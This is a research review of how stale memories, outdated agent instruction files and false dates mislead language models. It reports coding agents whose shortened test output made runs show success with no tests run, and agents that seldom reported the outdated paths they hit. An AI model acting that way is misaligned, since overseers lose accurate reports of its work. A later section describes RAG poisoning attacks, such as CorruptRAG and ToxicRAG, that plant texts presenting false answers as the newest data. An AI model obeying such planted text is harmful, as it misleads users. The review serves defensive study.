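Memory products often use a language model to turn conversations into short, self-contained facts, a process called consolidation. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two such products, mem0 and LangMem, a chatty message about a broken coffee machine, which also mentioned that Alice "made admin last Friday". mem0 stored that she "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored that she "was promoted to admin last week".

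The sentence was true when LangMem wrote it, but an agent that reads it in September and counts back from the current date will date the promotion to late August.

Developers handle phrases such as "yesterday" in conflicting ways. The benchmark *DyadMem* (2026) requires memory software to convert "yesterday" into a calendar date when the conversation's date makes that possible, and forbids it to add words such as "currently". *TiMem* (2026) instead tells the model that summarizes a session to keep "last week" and not work out the date. *What Deserves Memory* (2025) has the model convert such phrases when it answers. Its prompt gives the example of a memory from 4 May 2022 that mentions a trip to India "last year", which places the trip in 2021. But if the software had rewritten that memory in 2023 and given it a new timestamp, the model would place the trip in 2022. The prompt also tells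 the model to prefer the most recent memory when two conflict, so the new timestamp could also lead it to choose this memory over one that is actually newer.

Kwon also tested what happens when a stored fact becomes outdated. In the test, Alice was first an administrator and later only a viewer, and an agent had to decide what she could access. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their notes, and the agent never wrongly granted access in 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products' notes still listed her promotion, and the agent wrongly granted access in 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's.

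mem0's notes gave an approximate calendar date and LangMem's a relative one, so a difference of one request suggests that the relative date contributed little to these errors. Kwon did not change the date phrase while keeping everything else the same, however, so its own effect remains unknown.

Losing the uncertainty in the original remark mattered more. When a note listed Alice as an administrator without qualification, all five models tested wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "probably" in the note, the two Claude models made no wrong grants, and the other three wrongly granted 24% to 40%. But "reportedly" made no difference in four of the five models. Consolidation tends to remove such words, which gives later readers less reason to check whether the fact still holds.

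### Small changes in wording

Even the form of a verb can suggest how long something will last. "I am working at Corvida" sounds more temporary than "I work at Corvida". In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 381 usable pairs of statements that differed only in this way. In 210 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works", or made a similar change, and kept the simple form in the other statement. The reverse never happened. The memory system mem0 made the same change in 49 of 128 statements. In another test, it removed the words "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually leaving a date.

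The wording of a note affected some models that read it later. GLM-5.2 acted on eight-month-old notes without checking with the user in 64% of cases when the note used "works" and in 40% when it used "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference, and Kimi K2.6 showed the opposite. The researchers counted only whether a model checked first, not whether its action was wrong.

A date in the note could make a model more careful. GLM-5.2 checked almost every mem0 note that included a phrase such as "as of January 2026". But an empty date field was misleading. Graphiti, another memory system, leaves a fact's end date blank if it has no information about when the fact stops being true. When the researchers displayed this blank as "valid until: not set", all three models tested judged temporary-sounding facts more likely to still be true.

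Consolidation can also lose other information. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a simple two-round search of the original conversations. On LongMemEval, every system scored lower than this search with each of the three models tested.

### When a correct note becomes outdated

A note can mislead even if the software never rewrites it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May. The agent saves the appointment, a plan to rest "tonight", and instructions to fast beforehand. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The appointment has passed, but the agent has no record of whether she attended.

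Su and colleagues collected 940 responses from five models to made-up situations of this kind, with all materials in Chinese. The models reliably looked up the current date, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for it. The error disappeared when the prompt gave both dates and stated that the appointment had passed. As in the earlier experiments with expired documents, models that had the dates did not always draw the right conclusion from them.

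### Old versions next to the new one

Memory searches often return several versions of the same fact. Poikarayil and colleagues, whose experiment above showed that an obsolete version can mislead a model even with the latest one in the prompt, also tested what happens when a search returns more text. Their memory held 455 numbered statements, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 questions about them. Accuracy fell from 45% with about four statements per question to 32% with about 34, even though every search had found the latest version of the fact. It fell from 25.7% to 12.2% on questions about facts that had an obsolete version, and from 100% to 88.5% on the others. The obsolete versions therefore caused most of the errors at either length.

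Murshed tested facts that had really changed, such as which team an athlete played for. For each of the 468 questions, two ways of managing the memory returned the same statement first, but one also kept old versions of the facts, which appeared lower in the results. When the prompt had no dates, keeping the old versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points in one model and 65.6 in another. A measure based only on the first result would have rated the two methods as equal.

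Sorting by date also left old versions in the results. When Murshed sorted the two most similar results by timestamp, the current value came first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%, but the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated version for 97.4%. One of the two models answered less accurately from the sorted results than from the unsorted ones.

### Changes that nobody states outright

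People rarely say which of their earlier remarks no longer apply. *STALE* tests whether agents can work this out. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant should no longer suggest a bike route.

In half of the 400 scenarios, the new remark is about the same thing as the old one, such as the city where someone lives. In the other half, a change in one area affects another, the way the broken leg affects the commute. Each scenario has three questions. The first asks whether the old fact still holds, the second takes the old fact for granted, and the third asks for help that depends on the current situation. The table gives the share of correct responses for each kind of scenario, with the same-subject scenarios first.

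| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Help depends on the current situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but often accepted the premise when a question assumed the fact was still true. Google released this model in February 2026 and has since released stronger ones, so current models may do better.

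LightMem scored highest of the five existing memory systems tested, at 17.8% overall. The other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, below the 8.7% that GPT-4o-mini achieved without a memory system, although GPT-4o-mini worked from a shortened history. When a new remark arrived, LightMem found the old fact among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old facts for an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new versions. When a later question was directly about the old fact, LightMem's search ranked the old version first 88.2% of the time and the new one 5.2%. Adding a newly dated memory does little good if the old one remains available and matches the question more closely.

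### Instruction files that agents treat as current

Coding agents rely on another kind of stored note. At the start of each session, Claude Code reads a project's CLAUDE.md file, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, reads AGENTS.md. These files explain how to build, test and write code for the project. Their lines are often plain commands such as "Use print() for progress messages", with no date to make them look recent. These lines can become outdated when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after their first version.

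Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code consistently used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. Across 160 runs, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

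Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to prioritize instructions. Adding one sentence that gave the code priority reversed most of the agents' choices, which supports this explanation. Still, following the file isn't always a mistake. A team may write down a new convention before updating the old code, and an undated line doesn't show which came first.

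Outdated paths are a clearer case, because the agent can see that a folder no longer exists. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real outdated instructions from open-source projects: a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, the old location of a piece of code, and a procedure that used an old folder. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with the instruction left outdated, corrected, or removed, for a total of 732 runs including repeats. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent tried to use the old path.

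| Instruction | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Agents used an outdated instruction when their task required what it described. In the first project, every bug fix ended with running the tests, but no task in the second required the file that had moved. In the third, some agents looked in the old folder even after the researchers removed the instruction, because the structure of the code suggested looking there.

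The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so success rates alone would not have shown the problem. The outdated test command found no tests to run, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command.

The extra work was harder to measure. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to tell whether the outdated command made it do extra work. The study tested each type of instruction in only one project, so the effect of the instruction type can't be separated from the effect of the project. It covers only small bugs, two models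 from one company and one coding tool, and it does not show how often agents encounter outdated instructions in everyday work.

In 130 of the 133 runs where agents used an outdated path, they found the current one, usually within a few steps. They mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of those runs. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would have started with the same outdated line.

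## Why larger models are sometimes fooled more, and sometimes less

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes, but misleading dates don't always fool them less. Larger models were fooled less in some experiments, while size had no consistent effect in others. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests of stale notes, larger models were fooled more.

### What the Qwen3 tests established

The claim covers only four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Giving a stale note a later date than the current record increased reliance on the note more in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. The effect didn't grow with every increase in model size. In the factorial experiment, it was weakest in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 15 percentage points, and strongest in the 8-billion-parameter model, at 56.

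The effect is statistically significant in each of the four models, but that doesn't show that the models differ. If a newer date raised reliance by 5 points in one model and by 8 in another, each with a margin of error of 6 points, only the 8-point effect would be statistically significant. The 3-point difference between the models could still easily be due to chance.

Hu and Ramachandran therefore tested the differences between models directly. They repeatedly drew random samples of their scenarios, calculated the effect for two models on each sample, and subtracted one from the other. Using the same sample for both models prevents an unusually tricky scenario from distorting the result for only one of them.

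| Feature of the stale note | 8 billion minus 0.6 billion | Two larger models minus two smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Newer date | +0.302 | +0.333 |
| Placed first | −0.326 | −0.226 |
| No label | +0.098 | +0.005 |
| Official-sounding source | +0.008 | +0.011 |

For the date, the 95% intervals are 0.269 to 0.336 and 0.309 to 0.356. Removing the label affected the largest model more than the smallest, but the difference disappears when the models are averaged in pairs, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model responded most. The date has a larger effect on the bigger models whether the comparison is between the largest and smallest models or between the paired averages.

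These intervals don't account for the templates that scenarios share. Accounting for them widened the intervals for single effects by at most a factor of 2.2. If the interval for the difference between the largest and smallest models widened by that much, it would still run from about 0.23 to 0.38.

### The Llama models

Hu and Ramachandran ran the same scenarios on three Llama models. The last column of the table gives the results from the Benefit suite, where the stale note is the only source of the answer.

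| Model | Effect of a newer date | Reliance when the note is the only source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.06 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.53 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.41 | 100% |

In Llama, as in Qwen3, the date had much less effect on the smallest model than on the largest. But the effect was 12 points weaker in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, so the effect doesn't rise steadily with size. Those two models come from different Llama releases, which could account for some of the difference.

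The weak effect in the smallest Llama may have little to do with dates, because a model that struggles with the whole task will seem resistant to any particular cue. None of the four features changed its reliance by more than about 6 points, and it followed the note less than half the time even when it had no other information. In one condition, the scoring program couldn't read about 15% of its answers and counted them as not following the note, which lowers the measured reliance.

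### Reading a date and acting on it

Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models read dates more accurately and therefore act on them more. A model that can't identify the later of two dates can't use their order, whether that order is helpful or misleading. In a separate test of timestamp reading, the larger models answered correctly, and models with higher accuracy tended to rely more on the stale note.

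This correlation across a few models doesn't establish the cause. Anything else that improves with size, such as following instructions, would also correlate with reliance. A model that reads a date correctly when asked about it may not use that date when it chooses a meeting room. Hu and Ramachandran call their explanation plausible but say they can't rule out other differences between the models. Stronger evidence would come from making the dates easier or harder for a single model to read and checking whether its reliance changed.

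The 1.7-billion-parameter model also fits this explanation poorly. If it reads dates at least as well as the smallest model, better reading alone should make the effect stronger, but the measured effect was 11 points weaker.

A toy calculation shows what else might be involved. Suppose a model must read the date correctly before it can act on it:

effect of a newer date = chance of reading the date × chance of obeying it once read

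All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Imaginary model | Chance of reading | Chance of obeying | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The medium model is less likely than the small one to follow a date it has read, but a newer date affects it more than twice as much because it reads dates far more often. The large model reads dates best but is affected least, because it usually ignores them when they are unreliable. If real models developed this way, the effect of a misleading date would first grow with model size and then shrink. A study covering only part of this size range could find either trend.

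The calculation also shows that a single measured effect can't separate how often a model reads the dates from how often it acts on the ones it reads. Under these assumptions, the smallest Qwen3 model's effect of 0.26 could come from reading about a quarter of the dates and acting on all of those, or from reading all the dates and acting on about a quarter.

One result from a separate test suggests that a larger model can also disregard a misleading cue. In that test, an official-sounding note contradicted the user's first-hand statement, and the error was to follow the note. When the prompt included a "current context" label, the 8-billion-parameter model never followed the note.

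### More accuracy to lose

A larger model can also lose more accuracy without being any easier to mislead, because it has more right answers to lose. When given the altered documents on the RGB questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost more than twice as many points as the 4-billion one, but the two lost nearly the same share of their original accuracy, 78% and 74%. When the models wrote their answers freely, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 94% of its accuracy and the 8-billion one lost 90%. Most of the increase in points lost on RGB therefore comes from the larger models' higher original accuracy.

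That can't explain the effect of dates in the Safety suite, where all four models were right at least 98% of the time without a note.

### Where larger models resist better

When Fang and colleagues added invented dates to search results, larger models changed their rankings less. On the 2021 queries, the average passage moved 5.0 places with Llama-3-8B and 2.6 with Llama-3-70B. For the Qwen2.5 models, the average move fell from 3.5 places with 7 billion parameters to 1.9 with 72 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo moved passages by an average of 3.6 places, and the more capable GPT-4o moved them by 1.8.

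The pairwise test gave less uniform results. The researchers put the newer date on the passage each model had rejected, then checked whether the model switched to that passage. Llama-3-70B switched less often than Llama-3-8B when both passages were irrelevant (11% against 22%), but more often when both were highly relevant (30% against 24%). Qwen2.5-7B switched less often than Llama-3-70B at every level of relevance, although it has a tenth as many parameters.

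Some of the larger models' advantage may be general stability, since the study couldn't separate the effect of the dates from random reordering.

Larger models also tend to resist social pressure better. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters questions with one right and one wrong option. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a message such as an expert's endorsement of the wrong option. To find out why a model gave in, they measured how strongly it preferred the right answer:

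S = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The model switches when the pressure lowers S by more than its starting value. A model can therefore resist because its initial preference was strong or because the pressure has little effect on it.

Size helped in both ways among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the starting preference typically grew by 7.68 logits, and the pressure typically moved the larger model 1.44 logits less. Among base models, which lack this training, the starting preference grew by 2.88 logits, but the pressure moved the larger model 0.85 logits more. De Marez and colleagues note that earlier studies of size and social pressure had conflicting results and are hard to compare because their methods differ.

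Hu and Ramachandran found that larger Qwen3 models were more easily misled, but they see no contradiction. A larger model may resist a blunt claim that it is wrong and still trust a plausible sign that a note is newer. The evidence on dates also doesn't separate preference from pressure. Without a stale note, all the Qwen3 models nearly always chose the right action, but some may have preferred it only narrowly. The reliance figures don't show whether the larger models started with weaker preferences or whether the newer date affected them more.

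### Outdated documents on their own

A single outdated document produced no consistent trend with model size. The table gives the poisoning rates Ahmed and colleagues found when they told models to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
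| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

In both families, the larger model had a higher rate in medicine and a lower one in software. Each rate comes from only 37 to 75 questions, and in a simple comparison, only Llama's increase in medicine is clearly larger than chance would produce. Ahmed and colleagues also found no systematic effect of model size in a fuller analysis.

The rates for larger and smaller models also don't cover quite the same questions, because each rate counts only those the model got right without a document. A larger model that knows more may be tested on more obscure facts, which a document may override more easily. The instruction to follow the document could also raise the rate in larger models if they follow instructions more reliably. Neither explains the opposite trends in medicine and software.

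When the prompt gave the validity boundary, only the two larger models reliably switched from the old answer to the current one. In terms of the toy calculation, they used the same ability to read a date and act on it, but here it led to the right answer.

### Rival texts

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, found another case in which larger models were easier to mislead. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions the models could already answer. Some prompts contained only a text that contradicted the known answer, while others also contained a text that supported it. The researchers measured how often a model kept its original answer:

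memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + contradicting answers)

With only the contradicting text, every model's ratio for keeping its original answers was below 50%. With both texts, the ratios were generally higher, but larger models had lower ratios than smaller ones in the same family. In the Llama 2 family, the ratio fell by about 5 points from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by another 6 from 13 to 70 billion.

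The order of the texts also mattered. When the contradicting text came last, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept its original answer in 56% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter model in 39%. The two larger Qwen3 models also favoured the last item in the prompt, so this preference isn't limited to one model family.

The study provides less evidence about dates than its "temporal" category suggests. The researchers created these conflicts by inventing claims about the future, such as the actress Anne Hathaway winning the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, on 20 April 2033. None of the claims was a formerly true statement with a misleadingly new date. The figures for Llama 2 also average the results for these claims with those for ordinary false claims and texts about different people with the same name.

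Larger models can also favour old facts when there are no documents to compare. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) measured how often four models preferred an older fact even though they could give the newer one when the prompt included a time cue. The rate was lowest in the smallest model, at 4%, and reached 10% in another. The models differed in training data and cutoff dates as well as size, so the paper describes this as a trend rather than a demonstrated effect of size.

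### How far the task explains the difference

The results differ partly because the models had to do different things.

| Task | Study | Larger models compared with smaller ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rank dated passages by relevance | Fang and colleagues | Changed their rankings less |
| Choose between a newer-dated stale note and a current record | Hu and Ramachandran | More affected by the date in Qwen3, with no steady rise in Llama |
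| Choose between a text that supports a known answer and one that contradicts it | Su and colleagues | Abandoned the known answer more often |
| Resist one outdated document | Ahmed and colleagues | Worse in medicine, better in software |
| Apply a stated validity boundary | Ahmed and colleagues | Much more accurate |

These studies mostly tested different models, so the contrast could come from the models instead of the tasks. But the ranking study and the study of outdated documents both tested the same two sizes of Qwen2.5. The 72-billion-parameter version reordered dated passages less than the 7-billion-parameter one and applied stated boundaries far better, but it was no more resistant to outdated medical documents. It also did badly when Oh and colleagues swapped collection dates. A model that seems robust in one test can therefore be easily misled in another.

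Differences between the tasks plausibly explain this. An invented date doesn't make a passage more relevant, so a model that closely follows an instruction to rank by relevance should ignore the date. When two notes give different rooms for a meeting, the model has to use something other than the statements themselves to choose between them, and the date is an obvious candidate. When a single document contradicts what a model learned in training, there is no second date to compare, so the outcome depends more on how strongly the model favors its original answer and whether the prompt includes an instruction to follow the document.

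The task can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Safety suite, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the stale note far less often than the 1.7-billion one at level 1, but more often at level 3, where the note was more convincing. The models were choosing between the same kinds of rival sources throughout, so the cues attached to the note must also matter. None of these studies gave the same models all the tasks with the same dated texts, which would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the cues.

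### Thinking before answering

Hu and Ramachandran also switched on Qwen3's thinking mode for the smallest and largest models in the Benefit suite. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, still followed the stale note every time, and the smallest model's reliance on the note rose from 92% to 99%.

They conclude that thinking does not remove the problem, but thinking had little chance to help in this test because nothing in the prompt could show that the note was out of date. The comparison doesn't show whether thinking would help a model choose between an outdated note with a newer date and a current record. That may depend on the model, since reasoning helped some models much more than others in the collection-date experiment.

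Longer reasoning can also make a model focus more on irrelevant text. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and inserted unrelated statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable. Longer reasoning had little effect on older tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Increasing a model's size and lengthening its reasoning can therefore lead to different errors. The experiments did not test misleading dates.

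### Size, capability and current models

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to capability. As Hu and Ramachandran point out, their models also differ in training data, tuning and architecture. Poikarayil and colleagues found that an obsolete fact misled Qwen3-14B much less often than Qwen2.5-7B, but the larger model also belonged to a newer generation. Either difference could have caused the improvement.

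De Marez and colleagues show how much the effect of size can depend on training. They compared 23 base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size. In 17 pairs, the instruction-tuned version was better at resisting the most effective form of pressure. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning made some of these small models much less resistant.

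Their results also show that it is risky to generalize from a few models. Averaged over all pairs of models, instruction tuning reduced the share of abandoned answers from 23.3% to 16.3%. This reduction was statistically clear when they resampled the questions, but not when they resampled the pairs, because tuning reduced abandonment at some model sizes and increased it at others. Hu and Ramachandran resampled scenarios, so their intervals show how the four Qwen3 models would probably do on similar scenarios, but not how other models would do.

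Developers rarely publish parameter counts for the commercial models of 2026, so it is mostly impossible to compare these models by size, though stronger models can still be compared with weaker ones. In *STALE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 22.4%. But that benchmark doesn't vary dates, so it can't show whether the stronger model is more or less sensitive to them.

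Like the larger open models in the study of outdated documents, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a much higher poisoning rate in medicine than in software. Its high accuracy without a document did little to protect it in medicine.

Newer models also vary in how they respond to dates. Swapping the collection dates on Wikipedia pages hardly affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on time in the test by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, but time was a legitimate clue there. Neither experiment gave these models both a correct current record and a stale note with a newer date, the combination that misled the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

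## False dates as a means of manipulation

The old refund page got its new date by accident, when an employee corrected a phone number. People can also create false signs of recency on purpose. A website owner can change a page's date without updating its content. A stranger can plant text that presents a false answer as the latest information. Someone with access to a company's files can put a new date on an old policy. These methods require different kinds of access and affect different parts of the system.

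| Who | What is false | Access needed | Step affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher that re-dates an unchanged page | The date | Control of its own website | Search and ranking, and the answer if the model sees the date |
| Attacker who plants a text described as the latest data | The content | A way to add a document to the collection, such as a public wiki | The search, which has to find the text, and the model, which has to believe it |
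| Someone who alters the date of a genuine old text | The date | Write access to stored dates, or to software that passes them on | Ranking by date, and the answer if the model sees the date |

### Google's rules for publishers

Website owners call the first practice "date bumping". Search Engine Roundtable reported a complaint that the business magazine Fast Company had changed the dates of old articles to the current day. In 2013 the site had described a similar practice at the BBC and USA Today.

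Google (2019) allows a new date when an article has changed substantially, but tells publishers not to "artificially freshen a story" without significant new information or another compelling reason. It also forbids them to delete an article and redirect readers to a barely altered new copy. According to Search Engine Journal, John Mueller of Google said that software that changes dates automatically won't hurt a site, but that owners who set dates by hand should change them only after significant edits.

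Google employee Gary Illyes said in 2017 that a site that fakes dates can lose the dates beside its search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017). His statement does not show how consistently Google applies this penalty or whether AI systems that use its search results apply the same checks.

### Whether re-dating brings citations

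The most direct measurement comes from On-Page.ai, a company that sells a tool for refreshing web pages. In *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date*, Lancheres (2026) took 89 pages that ranked on Google's first page of results and claimed an update within the past year, and compared each with a copy the Internet Archive had saved before the claimed update. In 41 (46%), less than 2% of the sentences had changed. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, cited 24 of those 41 pages (59%) and 18 of the 35 pages with substantial updates (51%).

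The figures don't establish Lancheres's conclusion that re-dating appears to increase visibility in AI answers. The eight-point gap could easily be chance, because the groups are so small. More importantly, the re-dated pages should be compared with unchanged pages that kept their old dates. The AI Overview cited 80 of the 148 results that Google displayed with a date (54%), so the re-dated pages did about as well as dated pages in general.

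The figure of 46% is also uncertain. The comparison ignored short table cells and sentences in which only numbers had changed, so a page whose only update was new prices would count as unchanged. One guide to savings accounts had five different modification dates between May and July 2026, each with the time 11:00:50. Between mid-July and the check, 134 of its 137 sentences stayed the same, and the other three changed only in an "as of" date, which was a week later. That may be date bumping, but an editor could also have checked the interest rates every week and changed some of them in a table.

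In the much larger study by Chen and Koudas, older pages received slightly fewer citations than newer ones on the same website, but the researchers didn't measure re-dating. They downloaded each page once, after collecting the citations, so they couldn't tell whether a newer page had new content or only a new date. In their controlled experiments, they varied the order of sources and the names of brands and publishers, but not dates.

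Their study also shows how a useless practice can look effective. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. The difference disappeared when pages were compared within the same website, because the sites that used such blocks most were cited more for other reasons. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) concluded that metadata, which includes dates, is crucial for being found by answer engines. But its data came from business-software pages at a single point in time, so they can't show what would happen if a site changed its dates.

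Studies of how new the cited pages are don't show whether false dates affect citations. Chen and colleagues took each page's date from its code and text, so an old page with a convincing false date would count as new. A proper test would assign new dates at random to unchanged pages and track their citations, which none of these studies did.

### Planted text that claims to be the latest

An attacker who plants a text can make up its age as well as its content. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests such an attack, called CorruptRAG. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer, but can't see the document collection or the inner workings of the search and the language model. The attacker adds one text per question. Part of the text resembles the question so that the search finds it. The rest dismisses the correct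 answer as outdated and presents a false one as confirmed by newer data.

Zhang and colleagues consider this access realistic because many RAG systems draw on sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Answer engines do cite such sites. In Chen and Koudas's data, Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations on home internet.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of three datasets, and the search passed five texts per question to the model. They compared CorruptRAG with an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which normally plants several texts per question to outnumber the correct ones but was limited to one in this comparison.

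In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested both attacks on other models, along with their own attack of the same name. Their attack plants a short invented history in which the accepted answer was once standard, later events overturned it, and several authorities now agree on the false answer. The table gives the share of questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer under each attack, as a range across models and datasets.

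| Attack, one planted text per question | Zhang and colleagues, four GPT models | Lu and colleagues, four small open models |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the search model | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| Direct instruction to give the false answer | 64–95% | Not tested |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 85–97% | 55–77% |
| AuthChain, invented evidence and authority | Not tested | 53–83% |
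| ToxicRAG | Not tested | 61–91% |

PoisonedRAG succeeded in 48% to 75% of cases when Zhang and colleagues gave it access to the search model's internal parameters. Overall, it was no more effective than with less access.

CorruptRAG did much worse in the newer test, but the two studies used different language models, search models and samples of questions, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The GPT models in the first study date from 2023 and 2024, and neither study shows how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

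The newer test also made the attack easier on one dataset, where the collection held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 genuine ones. ToxicRAG did worst, at 61% to 63%, on the dataset with more than 9,000 genuine passages. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the attacks may not all have faced the same questions, so ToxicRAG's lead of 0 to 11 points over the best rival attack is uncertain.

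Neither study measured how much the claim of newness contributes. Zhang and colleagues removed words such as "latest" and "outdated" one at a time, with little effect, but the remaining words still presented the false answer as newer. Lu and colleagues varied the number of invented authorities but didn't test a version without the story of an update. AuthChain relies on made-up evidence and authority rather than newness, and came within 11 points of ToxicRAG in every test. A claim to be the latest may therefore help, but a planted text can succeed without one. Ahmed and colleagues came closer to isolating the claim with their header experiment, in which the words "most current" misled one small model more often and barely affected another.

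Some of the questions have answers that can't go out of date. One example in the ToxicRAG paper is the question of who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, and the planted answer is Hugh Grant. An old cast list can contain a mistake, but no later event can change who appeared in the film. A model that checked whether the fact could have changed would have reason to distrust a claimed update.

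### Genuine old text with a false date

An attacker usually needs access inside the system to alter the date of someone else's document. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) lists three places where retrieved text could be tampered with: a compromised cache between the search and the prompt, the document store, and the software that formats passages for the model. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) covers systems that work offline with packaged collections of documents, and considers threats from insiders, compromised publishers and compromised build software. Neither study altered dates, but the same access would often make that possible.

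If a system collects pages from the open web, anyone can copy an old official notice to another website and give the copy a new date. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of defences against planted documents, assumes that an attacker controls every field a document declares about itself, and its filter ignores all such fields. These normally include any date supplied with the document.

Invented text at least contains something to check, such as a claim that no other source supports or a statement that the named institution never made, but detection can still fail. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to find the planted texts, it flagged 95% of the direct instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, a lower rate than the 20% of harmless texts it flagged by mistake. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that many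 defences look for text that stands out, while attackers increasingly write fluent text that fits the collection.

A genuine old text with a false date fits the collection even better. Its wording and source are authentic, its statements were once true, and copies elsewhere may confirm them. If most pages on a subject predate a rule change, checking the text against other sources could make it look more reliable. Only the date is false, so exposing it requires outside information, such as an earlier copy or a record of the replacement.

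A digital signature, which shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, solves only part of the problem. If the signature covers the date, changing the date invalidates the signature. But the signature on an old version remains valid after a new version appears, so an attacker can pass off the old version as current. Security researchers call this a rollback attack. In an example from *An End-to-End Encryption Solution for Enterprise Content Applications* (2020), Bob withdraws Alice's permission to edit a file, and Alice replaces the new permission record with an older one she had saved. The old record passes the signature check, so she can edit the file again.

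*Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018) points out that someone can replace the entire contents of a disk with an older copy, and that users can't detect this without trusted information kept elsewhere. The same could happen in a RAG system. If someone restored the original refund page and the system recorded the day of the restoration as the collection date, the page would have a valid signature and a recent date.

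*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attacker who changes the capture time of a genuine photograph to make a past disaster look current. A checking tool that displays the camera's ordinary, unprotected data would show the false time, but a stricter tool that accepts only protected data would not.

### What researchers have tested

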